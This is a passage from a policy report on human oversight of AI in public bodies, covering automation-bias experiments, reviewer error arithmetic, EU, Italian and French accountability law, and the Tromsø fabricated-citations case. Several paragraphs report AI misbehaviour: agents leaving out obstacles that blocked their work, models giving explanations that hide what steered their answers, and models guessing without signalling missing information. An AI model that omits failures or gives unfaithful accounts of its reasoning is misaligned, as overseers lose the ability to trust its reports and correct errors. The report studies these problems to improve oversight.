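Participants were no more willing to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when an AI's recommendation strongly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the generic AI shifted their choices against Italians. Its effect on gender bias is less clear. Participants who decided alone favoured women, and according to the study's summary, the generic AI turned this into a bias against women. In the detailed analysis, male participants showed this reversal, but participants overall still favoured women,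 though less strongly.

The AI did not help participants choose better applicants either:

| Average result | Deciding alone | With the generic AI | With the fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: points repaid on a loan of 100 | 109 | 110 | 107 |
| Bankers, if they had always followed the AI | – | 120 | 115 |
| Recruiters: sums completed by the person hired | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Recruiters, if they had always followed the AI | – | 65 | 61 |

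The advantage of following the AI would probably shrink with new applicants, because the researchers did not test their models on a separate set of people. In a conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is good. The AI Act does not mention this tendency, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias it names. An overseer who resists automation bias can still do the job badly by rejecting good advice.

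In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they wanted feedback on how their decisions turned out and clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. In the experiment, they saw only six characteristics of each applicant and could not investigate further, so a caseworker who can open the file or phone the claimant has a better chance of finding a mistake.

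### Reviewing answers from language models

Newer studies look at people who review text from language models. In a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

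In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial was small, but the doctors had been trained in AI and very likely knew it could be wrong.

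AI can also make people less willing to admit that they do not know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it.

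In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. Paying people for accuracy helped only partly. When the researchers paid 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and reminded people of this before every question, people with AI still declined to answer only 8% of the time, against 41% without it. These experiments suggest that an overseer who ought to ask a colleague or request more evidence may accept a fluent answer instead. They do not measure whether AI helps people overall, because the advice was wrong by design.

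In the film trivia task, participants had nothing to check the AI against. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper et al., 2026) tested a task closer to an official's work, in which participants checked details that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and some had an AI-written explanation of the answer. The paragraphs were faster to use than the article and led to similar accuracy. The explanations were also fast to use, but participants who read them were less likely to notice errors.

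Human review can work well when the reviewer has good evidence. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. Someone checking a transcript can often compare it with a recording or their memory of the conversation.

There is also some evidence from real clinics that doctors do not simply copy AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who did not. This result does not show that the doctors would have caught a serious error.

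Outside experiments, many people may not check AI output at all. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. Officials with a duty to review may check more often, but employers can't assume that people will check on their own initiative.

### What earlier research had found

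Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In all three, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert, which the researchers call selective adherence.

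The researchers did not find selective adherence in their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination. The Joint Research Centre's later experiment supports part of their account. In that experiment, participants' own preferences influenced whom they chose just as much with an AI as without one.

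Wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

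The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

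The experiments in that analysis appeared before mid-2023, so few involved today's language models. A newer study of 185 medical students, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, fits the pattern. AI improved the students' diagnoses overall, and the weakest students gained most, but 26 students became less accurate while 65 became more accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so the students did not seem to know whether its influence had helped them.

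### When review leaves 49 errors out of 50

An overseer can catch many of a system's errors and still barely reduce the total, because overseers also overturn correct outputs. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 40% of them, or 20, but wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 19 new errors. Reviewing all 1,000 cases has reduced the total from 50 errors to 49.

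The table shows what different changes would do. The figures are rounded, and the assumptions in the last two rows are invented.

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Correct outputs overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The original reviewer | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Wrongly overturns 1% instead of 2% | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Catches 80% of errors instead of 40% | 10 | 19 | 29 |
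| A second person checks every overturned output, restoring 16 of the 19 correct ones but also 2 of the 20 errors | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| The reviewer checks only 200 doubtful cases, which contain 40 of the errors, and catches 80% of those | 18 | 3 | 21 |

Concentrating on doubtful cases helps most in this example. The reviewer has five times as long for each case and far fewer correct outputs to overturn by mistake. If the extra time did not improve the catch rate, 37 errors would remain, still fewer than after reviewing everything. But the office needs a reliable way to identify doubtful cases, and the probabilities from the Department for Transport's model did not provide one.

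The second check on overturned outputs adds the least work of the changes, since it covers only 39 cases. It would also catch a reviewer who overrides the system out of prejudice. But the office should keep using a correct output, or pause the case, while the second person decides. Otherwise a busy manager could delay every claimant the reviewer is trying to help.

If the system is more accurate, this reviewer can add more errors than they remove. If the system made only 25 errors in 1,000 cases, the reviewer would catch 10 and introduce about 20, leaving about 35 errors instead of 25. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 4.8% of cases. An office that upgrades its software should therefore test its reviewers again.

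The calculation counts all errors equally, but they are seldom equally serious. If the 20 errors that the reviewer catches are wrongful refusals of benefits and the 19 new ones are small overpayments, the review may be well worth doing, but it does more harm than good if the reverse is true.

### Why current output is hard to check

As systems improve, reviewers see fewer errors, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a target in a series of images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The same problem probably arises when people review policy briefs, though that task differs from searching images. Trials in which 30% or 50% of the output is wrong may therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers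 would catch in an office.

Language models also guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to answer a question correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

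These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If one guesses on 59% of the other 300, it gives 177 wrong answers, while one that guesses on 4% gives 12. The second model leaves more questions unanswered, but a reviewer can see which ones. A model that guesses more may also know more, so a ministry should compare both the share of correct answers and the rate of guessing before it chooses a model.

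*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that the Open Data Institute tested leading models on tens of thousands of public-service questions and found that the models repeatedly failed to indicate when they lacked information.

Checking that a source exists is no longer enough, because a real source may not support the claim it is cited for. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of invented citations in research papers, describes this problem as more common and harder to detect than invented citations. It also suggests that such errors may be more common in government reports, which lack the citation databases that make scientific papers easier to check. A reviewer who opens the link to a real study on rent control may be reassured and not read far enough to learn that it found the opposite of what the report claims.

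A system that carries out a series of steps can also fail to report what went wrong. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. An agent that cannot open one of 12 studies might summarise the other 11 without mentioning the problem.

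*Read and Ignore* (2026) tested agents on public-service tasks and found similar failures. Agents with discretion read records but did not act on them, and agents instructed to act did so without reading the records. The main short-term risks were missing work and documents that contradicted the records. A European university used the test to choose an admissions assistant. It compared each result with the records and gave models no credit simply for producing more documents. An office could do the same by listing the records an agent should have used, then checking whether its output reflects them.

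### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Fairly good experimental evidence supports having people decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted AI advice, including asking for their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 people, these methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the methods that reduced it most.

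For long documents, asking reviewers good questions before they start may be enough to reduce overreliance on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Combining this with a second exercise, in which they considered what would happen if a step changed, seemed to bring no benefit. Participants thought the second exercise was more helpful, so an office that chooses its review procedure by staff preference could easily choose a less effective one.

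Warnings about particular outputs also look promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on the average judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

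The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be small. The other models may also make the same mistakes as the first, in which case a green light would make a wrong answer more convincing. Still, the method is one way for an office to find the doubtful cases that deserve most of a reviewer's time.

Spain's AI agency recommends a forced-error mode, which plants test errors for reviewers to find. This has good support from research on visual search, especially if offices repeat the exercise regularly and tell reviewers what they missed. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that short retraining sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Researchers would still need to show that planted errors work for benefit claims or policy briefs.

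Explanations have a mixed record in helping people catch a system's errors. The AI-written explanations that Irons and colleagues tested made errors harder to notice, perhaps because the researchers had asked the model to justify its answer. In an experiment that researchers described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. For most policy work, a link to the exact passage in the source is safer than a written justification of the AI's answer.

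Most of the evidence for workload limits is indirect. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed earlier research and found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. Their review gives no exact limit for a caseworker, so an office has to measure its own work. For example, *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note.

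The case for letting staff override a system without penalty rests more on principle than on tested effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that when an office measures how many cases staff process, overriding the system should not harm their careers. This makes sense because a caseworker who loses a bonus for slow work has a reason to agree with the system. But in the calculation above, wrongly overturning one more percentage point of correct outputs would add almost ten errors. Staff need to learn which of their overrides were right, as well as have permission to make them.

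De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls about possible child abuse in a US county, where a technical fault had caused the risk tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had information from the call and from other records, which probably helped them notice the errors.

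### Should an agency have to prove that oversight works?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that they require oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot provide. He argues that these policies can make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

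Green proposes oversight by institutions instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, similarly argues that people should serve as overseers only where their effectiveness is proven for the case at hand.

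The AI Act requires a public body's fundamental rights impact assessment to describe human oversight, but not to show that the oversight works.

The best defence of individual oversight is that approval before deployment cannot anticipate every case. No committee would have known about the fault in the child-abuse tool, because it arose in use, but the staff who took the calls could notice that something was wrong. An overseer can also consider circumstances the system has no data on, such as a claimant's recent stay in hospital. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues supports this argument where people know more than the system, but offers little support where they do not.

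Green's proposal allows human reviewers, so the disagreement is about what an agency should do when nobody knows whether they are effective. Green would have the agency wait to use the tool, while a defender of individual oversight would let it start with a reviewer in place and correct problems as they appeared. For a tool that can stop someone's benefits, Green has the stronger case, because the agency's mistakes would harm claimants while it learned. For an internal research summary, a ministry can reasonably start with a careful reviewer and measure the results, since it can correct most mistakes before anyone acts on them.

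Even a serious trial may not show whether a reviewer helps. Suppose an agency tests the reviewer from the earlier example on 200 correct outputs, and the reviewer wrongly overturns four. The observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. If the reviewer also catches 40% of the system's 50 errors per 1,000 cases, the total number of errors after review could be from about 35 to 78 per 1,000. To find out whether the reviewer helps, the agency would need to test far more correct outputs, but most trials of oversight concentrate on incorrect ones.

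## Why does accountability stay with people, and where does the law say so?

Accountability stays with people and their organisations because the law gives an AI system no duties to answer for, and the system loses nothing if its answer is bad. A public body may use AI for part of its work, or in some countries for entire decisions, but a person or organisation must still explain and justify the result to someone who can impose consequences. The AI Act places all its duties on people and organisations, but does not state a general rule that they remain accountable. Italian and French law are more direct, at least for administrative decisions.

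### Accountability, cause, blame and liability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be one official or a whole organisation, and a forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to explain a failure in front of television cameras.

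Someone can be accountable in this sense without having caused a harm or deserving blame for it. Suppose the housing office's ranking tool puts a family 180th because the office uploaded an old income figure, and a clerk who has two minutes to review the file approves the rank.

| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| What caused the low rank? | The old figure, the tool's use of it and the clerk's missed check |
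| Who must explain it? | The city to the family or a court, and the director to the city council |
| Who deserves blame? | Perhaps the manager who gave one clerk 200 rankings a day, and the clerk much less |
| Who must pay? | The city, if the family has a valid legal claim; the city may then try to recover the money from the provider |

The tool appears only in the first row. The director may have to explain the error without having seen the file, and the council may accept the explanation and penalise nobody. A forum will still usually want to know the cause. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, whose description of accountability includes "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility".

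Bovens argues that transparency is not the same as accountability, because publishing information does not mean that any particular forum will examine it. A ministry that labels an unchecked chapter as AI-generated has disclosed how it produced the chapter but has not yet had to defend it to anyone.

Like courts, parliaments and audit offices can hold officials to account. They can ask about an AI system without first establishing its risk tier, which matters for analysis outside the high-risk list. When a court has nothing to review because the minister did not act on the rent control brief, a parliamentary committee can still ask the minister why, and an audit office can ask the ministry how it checked the evidence. The ECB's president also regularly answers questions in the European Parliament, although the bank is independent of governments.

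### Why an AI system cannot be the actor

Suppose the parliamentary committee wants the chatbot, rather than the minister, to answer for the brief. Bovens's definition shows where this fails:

1. **Obligation.** Legal duties bind human beings and organisations with legal status. A chatbot is neither, so it cannot have a duty to appear or to explain anything.
2. **Explanation.** The chatbot can generate reasons for its summary, but these are new output and may not describe what produced the summary. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used cues in the prompt to steer models towards particular answers. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues.
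3. **Questioning.** The committee can type in questions, but it cannot penalise the chatbot for a false answer as it might penalise a witness.
4. **Consequences.** The ministry can switch the chatbot off, and the provider can retrain it. The chatbot has no salary, post or property to lose, so any cost falls on the ministry or the provider.

The second point is the weakest, because officials also give reasons that played no part in their decisions. The others depend on legal status, which lawmakers can change. The law already treats companies as accountable, although nobody can imprison them. They own assets, and people speak for them. A parliament could in theory give an AI system legal status and a compensation fund, so the principle reflects a current legal choice more than a permanent fact about machines.

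### From an IBM slide to the AI Act

The best-known version of the principle is a slide that reads "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the slide to internal IBM training in 1979. The evidence for that origin is thin. Someone reportedly found the page among their father's work papers, a Twitter user posted it in February 2017, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched for the presentation several times without finding it.

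The slide's conclusion also doesn't follow from its premise. If a computer cannot be accountable, a government can forbid it to decide, or it can hold someone else accountable for what the computer decides, and European law does both.

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which asked the Commission to look into a long-term legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. They would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. One worry was that manufacturers could shift their liability onto a machine with no money of its own.

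The Commission never proposed legal personality for AI, and Parliament dropped the idea in October 2020. In a new resolution on civil liability, Parliament said it was unnecessary because harm involving AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system.

In 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, starting with human agency and oversight and ending with accountability. The guidelines were voluntary, and only some of the requirements became detailed law, including human oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act. Recital 27 repeats all seven requirements and explains each one except accountability. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. The Act has no equivalent rule for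 a public body that uses the system.

### Italy: the person remains responsible

The Italian Parliament's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Law 132/2025) puts this principle into statute. Under Article 14(2), public administrations may use AI only as a supporting tool when they prepare administrative measures. They must leave the decisions to a person, who remains solely responsible for the measures and procedures in which AI was used. Similar articles leave doctors to make medical decisions and judges to make every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence.

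Italy's 1990 general law on administrative procedure already requires each office to name an official in charge of every procedure, who has to establish the relevant facts. Read together, the two laws mean that if a tool marks an application as incomplete, the named official has to check whether it is, and cannot simply tell the applicant that the system rejected it. But Law 132/2025 does not specify whether "the person" is this official or the manager who signs the measure, when they are different people.

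Article 14(2) of the Italian law applies whatever the system's risk tier, so it covers some work that the AI Act's oversight rule does not. But it concerns administrative measures, and a brief that helps a minister think about rent control probably isn't part of preparing one. Under another article, the law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. The two provisions are consistent if Article 14(2) regulates how administrations decide rather than the systems they use. A separate decree has adapted Italian law to the AI Act since 23 October 2026, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (2026).

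The statute followed a body of administrative case law discussed by the legal scholar Francesco Manganaro. In 2018 an administrative court in Rome refused to accept decisions by algorithm, reasoning that the authority would be abdicating its function. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, was more permissive in 2019, when it ruled on an algorithm the education ministry had used to assign teachers to posts. It treated the algorithm as a tool within an ordinary administrative procedure, subject to the usual checks.

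Judgment 8472/2019 sets three principles, and AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo* describes the first two. The first gives people a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The second, non-exclusivity, requires a human contribution that can check, confirm or contradict the automated result. An official with only a "Confirm" button could not make that contribution. The third prohibits discrimination. The court also required that the decision be attributable to the body with the legal power to take it, and that this body be able to verify the algorithm's results.

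More recently, in judgment 4857/2025, the Council of State distinguished algorithmic decisions from tools that only support human ones. As Benelli (2025) quotes it, the court places support tools in the traditional view of computing as an aid to administrative work. Describing a tool as support would not settle how the GDPR treats it, as the *SCHUFA* judgment shows, though the Council of State's distinction might lead an office to describe every tool that way.

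### France: limits on systems that revise their own rules

France allows public authorities to make some individual decisions solely by algorithm. Its Constitutional Council reviewed the law permitting this in June 2018. The challengers argued that authorities would be giving up their power to assess individual situations, and that with self-learning algorithms they would not know which rules they had applied.

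The Council upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC, because the authority defines the rules and criteria in advance and because the law sets three conditions:

- The decision must state that it is based on an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which must then decide without relying solely on the algorithm. A court can review the decision too.
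- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

The Council then added a limit by requiring the authority to master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an understandable form, how the algorithm was applied to them. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

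This does not ban machine learning. An authority could arguably train a model, freeze it, test it and approve it, as long as the authority can explain individual results. It would be a problem if a vendor updated the model overnight, because nobody at the authority would have validated the new version. The limit also does not apply if an official really makes the decision and uses the model only as an aid.

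The ruling places these duties on the authority and does not require it to name an official. In practice, somebody has to approve each change before the authority uses it, and somebody else has to be able to decide an appeal without the algorithm. In Italy, the human contribution has to come before the decision is final, while in France it can come on appeal, which protects only people who know they can appeal and do so.

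### Who pays for an error

Someone who suffers damage because a public body relied on faulty AI output normally brings a claim against that body. Under Court of Justice case law, a national authority's breach of EU law leads to compensation only if the rule it broke gives individuals rights, the breach is sufficiently serious, and the breach directly caused the damage. Claims that do not involve EU law depend on national rules.

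Under the GDPR, people can also claim compensation for unlawful processing of their personal data. In *juris* (C-741/21, 2024), the Court of Justice held that an organisation cannot escape liability just by showing that someone acting under its authority failed to follow instructions. A city that told its clerk to check every ranking could not use the clerk's failure to do so as its only defence.

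Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union to compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties. The ECB pays for damage that it or its own staff cause. The conditions are much the same as for national authorities, and they are hard to meet when the institution has wide discretion, as it does in economic policy. In the example of the EU agency whose language model missed a company's laboratory, the company could have the refusal of its grant annulled and still receive no compensation, because it would have to prove that the breach was serious and that it would otherwise have won the grant. A company that lost money because of a mistaken growth forecast would have a much weaker case.

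A public body that has paid compensation can try to recover the money from the vendor, mainly under its contract. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, say €10,000, a city that has paid €50,000 in compensation bears at least €40,000. A Commission-backed group of public buyers has published model clauses for buying AI. These cover matters such as oversight and documentation but leave liability to the rest of the contract, so the buyer has to negotiate liability itself.

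The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help little here. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But only natural persons can claim under it, and only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so it doesn't cover a family's lost benefits or a city's compensation bill.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Even if adopted, the directive might not have applied to AI-assisted analysis, because according to its recitals it did not need to cover harm from a human decision for which AI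 had only provided information or advice.

Italy has since adopted its own presumption. Under Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, courts in civil cases presume that the violation caused the damage, as NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports. NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026) describes a draft decree that let injured people claim directly from an insurer but did not make insurance compulsory, so that right would not help them if the vendor was uninsured.

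### When an official pays or faces discipline

Officials seldom have to pay for damage caused by their ordinary mistakes. In Germany, the state normally compensates the victim and can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Article 22 of the EU Staff Regulations, which govern most EU officials, lets the Union recover its losses from an official only for serious misconduct.

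Discipline has a lower threshold. Under Article 86 of the same regulations, an official who fails in their obligations through simple negligence can face penalties from a written warning to removal from post. If the official handling the grant application never opened it, the agency could start disciplinary proceedings even though it could not make the official pay. If the official followed a reasonable procedure and still missed the model's error, the agency would have little reason to discipline them.

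Under Article 21, heads of service answer to their superiors for the authority they hold, and they remain responsible even when a subordinate is responsible too. A manager who assigns the checking to a junior colleague is therefore still responsible for how the manager set up the work.

Article 21a helps the junior colleague. An official who considers an order irregular must tell their superior. If the superior confirms the order in writing, the official has to carry it out unless it is manifestly illegal or breaches safety standards. An order to approve 200 files without time to read them might well be irregular, and telling the superior so by email would make it harder to blame the official later.

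### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argues in *The Responsibility Gap* that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. On the usual view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control to affect it. A machine that learns as it operates can act in ways its makers could not have predicted, and its operator did not write its rules and cannot inspect them. The cause of a harm may therefore lie outside anyone's control. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

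The argument applies to today's language models even though a provider usually fixes a model's parameters before release. Neither the engineers who trained the chatbot nor the official can predict what it will leave out of a summary of 12 rent control studies. Naming the official as responsible wouldn't give that official more control.

Matthias's gap mainly concerns moral responsibility. A court can order a city to pay, and a council can question its director, without finding anyone morally at fault. Someone also chose to use an unpredictable system for the task, and controlled that choice. This answers Matthias fairly well for a ranking tool with known error rates, but less so when every check before deployment was reasonable and the system still failed in a way nobody had thought of. The victim may then get money and an explanation, but have no wrongdoer to blame. For fully automated decisions,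 French law takes Matthias's first option by barring self-revising systems that the authority has not validated.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) raises the opposite worry, that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

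One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them when the speed readings failed. Public accounts still concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

Human oversight rules could deliberately create the same position. The clerk with 200 rankings a day will miss errors, and experiments on overseers suggest that people better placed to catch errors miss many too. If the clerk takes the blame each time, the city has less reason to hire more clerks and the provider has less reason to improve the tool. Law 132/2025 is open to this criticism. It makes the person solely responsible and requires administrations to provide training and organisational measures, but its Article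 14(4) requires them to do so with existing staff and money.

### Matching accountability to authority, information and time

An official should be accountable for an output only as far as they had the authority to change it, the information to judge it and the time to do both. Beyond that, whoever set those limits should be accountable.

Bovens offers some support for this. When many people contributed to a failure, a forum can pursue the organisation, its head, any member of it, or each individual for their own part. Bovens considers the last of these morally far more adequate for imposing penalties, because it looks at what people did rather than at their formal position. In the housing office, it would work roughly like this:

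- The clerk answers for the 28 rankings a day that there is time to check, provided the clerk can freeze a wrong one.
- The director answers for leaving the other 172 unchecked.
- The provider answers to the city and the market surveillance authority for a score that nobody can interpret.
- The city answers to the family in every case.

The last line is necessary because individuals can always argue that someone else had the time or the power. If the forum had to find the right individual before anyone answered, a family could wait years for an explanation.

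Information is the hardest of the three for a public body to supply, because the vendor usually has most of it. In November 2026 the European Group on Ethics and the Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. It recommends that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of their developers, and calls for stronger human oversight of uses that are hard to reverse. The statement is advisory and covers AI policy in general, not individual officials. But a ministry that has to rely on the vendor for a tool's error rate cannot give its staff or a parliamentary committee much better information than the vendor provided.

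For policy analysis, the review record can help with this. The reviewer of the rent control brief could add how long they had and what they left unchecked, for example that they had three hours and checked 18 of the 60 claims. The person who approves the brief can then ask for more checking or accept the risk, and will have to answer for that choice if one of the other 42 claims turns out to be wrong.

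## Who has answered when public bodies relied on faulty AI output?

In the best-documented cases, a city's education director, a consulting firm, a police chief and a national government answered for the faulty output, and nobody avoided responsibility by blaming the tool. The newer cases mostly involve staff using ordinary chatbots for research and drafting, uses that the AI Act would probably not have treated as high-risk. In an older Dutch case, software selected individual parents for checks, which is the kind of use Article 14 was written for.

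### Tromsø: seven studies that did not exist

In February 2025 the Norwegian city of Tromsø proposed closing eight schools and published a background report to support the plan. The city later commissioned an outside evaluation, PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025). It found that the project group had used ChatGPT to summarise an existing text about school size and then asked it for sources. Seven of the sources in the background report's research chapter did not exist.

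Several people had a chance to notice the errors. Someone left a comment in the working draft asking whether AI had generated the sources. The group started checking the reference list but did not finish, partly because its deadline moved two days earlier. Senior managers received the documents on a Friday, and the city published them the following Tuesday. PwC considers the managers' review too general to catch such errors, and found that no single person had final responsibility for quality. The city's AI policy barred staff from trusting AI text without checking it, but nobody had trained them to follow the policy.

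Staff at the local university discovered the problem in March 2025, when they could not find the studies while preparing a response to the consultation. They told the press. Giske, Skog and colleagues (2026) describe in *Skolen min* how their newspaper, iTromsø, then searched research databases and phoned academics cited in the report, who confirmed that the references were false.

The city stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal. Its education director, Kari Henriksen, gave up her post but stayed on as an adviser. In Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*, she says that a leader must take responsibility for errors in their area.

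The city's top administrator, Stig Tore Johnsen, left that autumn, and iTromsø's journalists list his departure among the results of their coverage. In *Kommunedirektøren og anbudsskandalen*, Rypeng, Endresen and colleagues (2026) of the rival paper Nordlys attribute it directly to a scandal over a building contract. Their account is more detailed and probably right. The AI error contributed indirectly, because it led both newspapers to ask how the city bought services.

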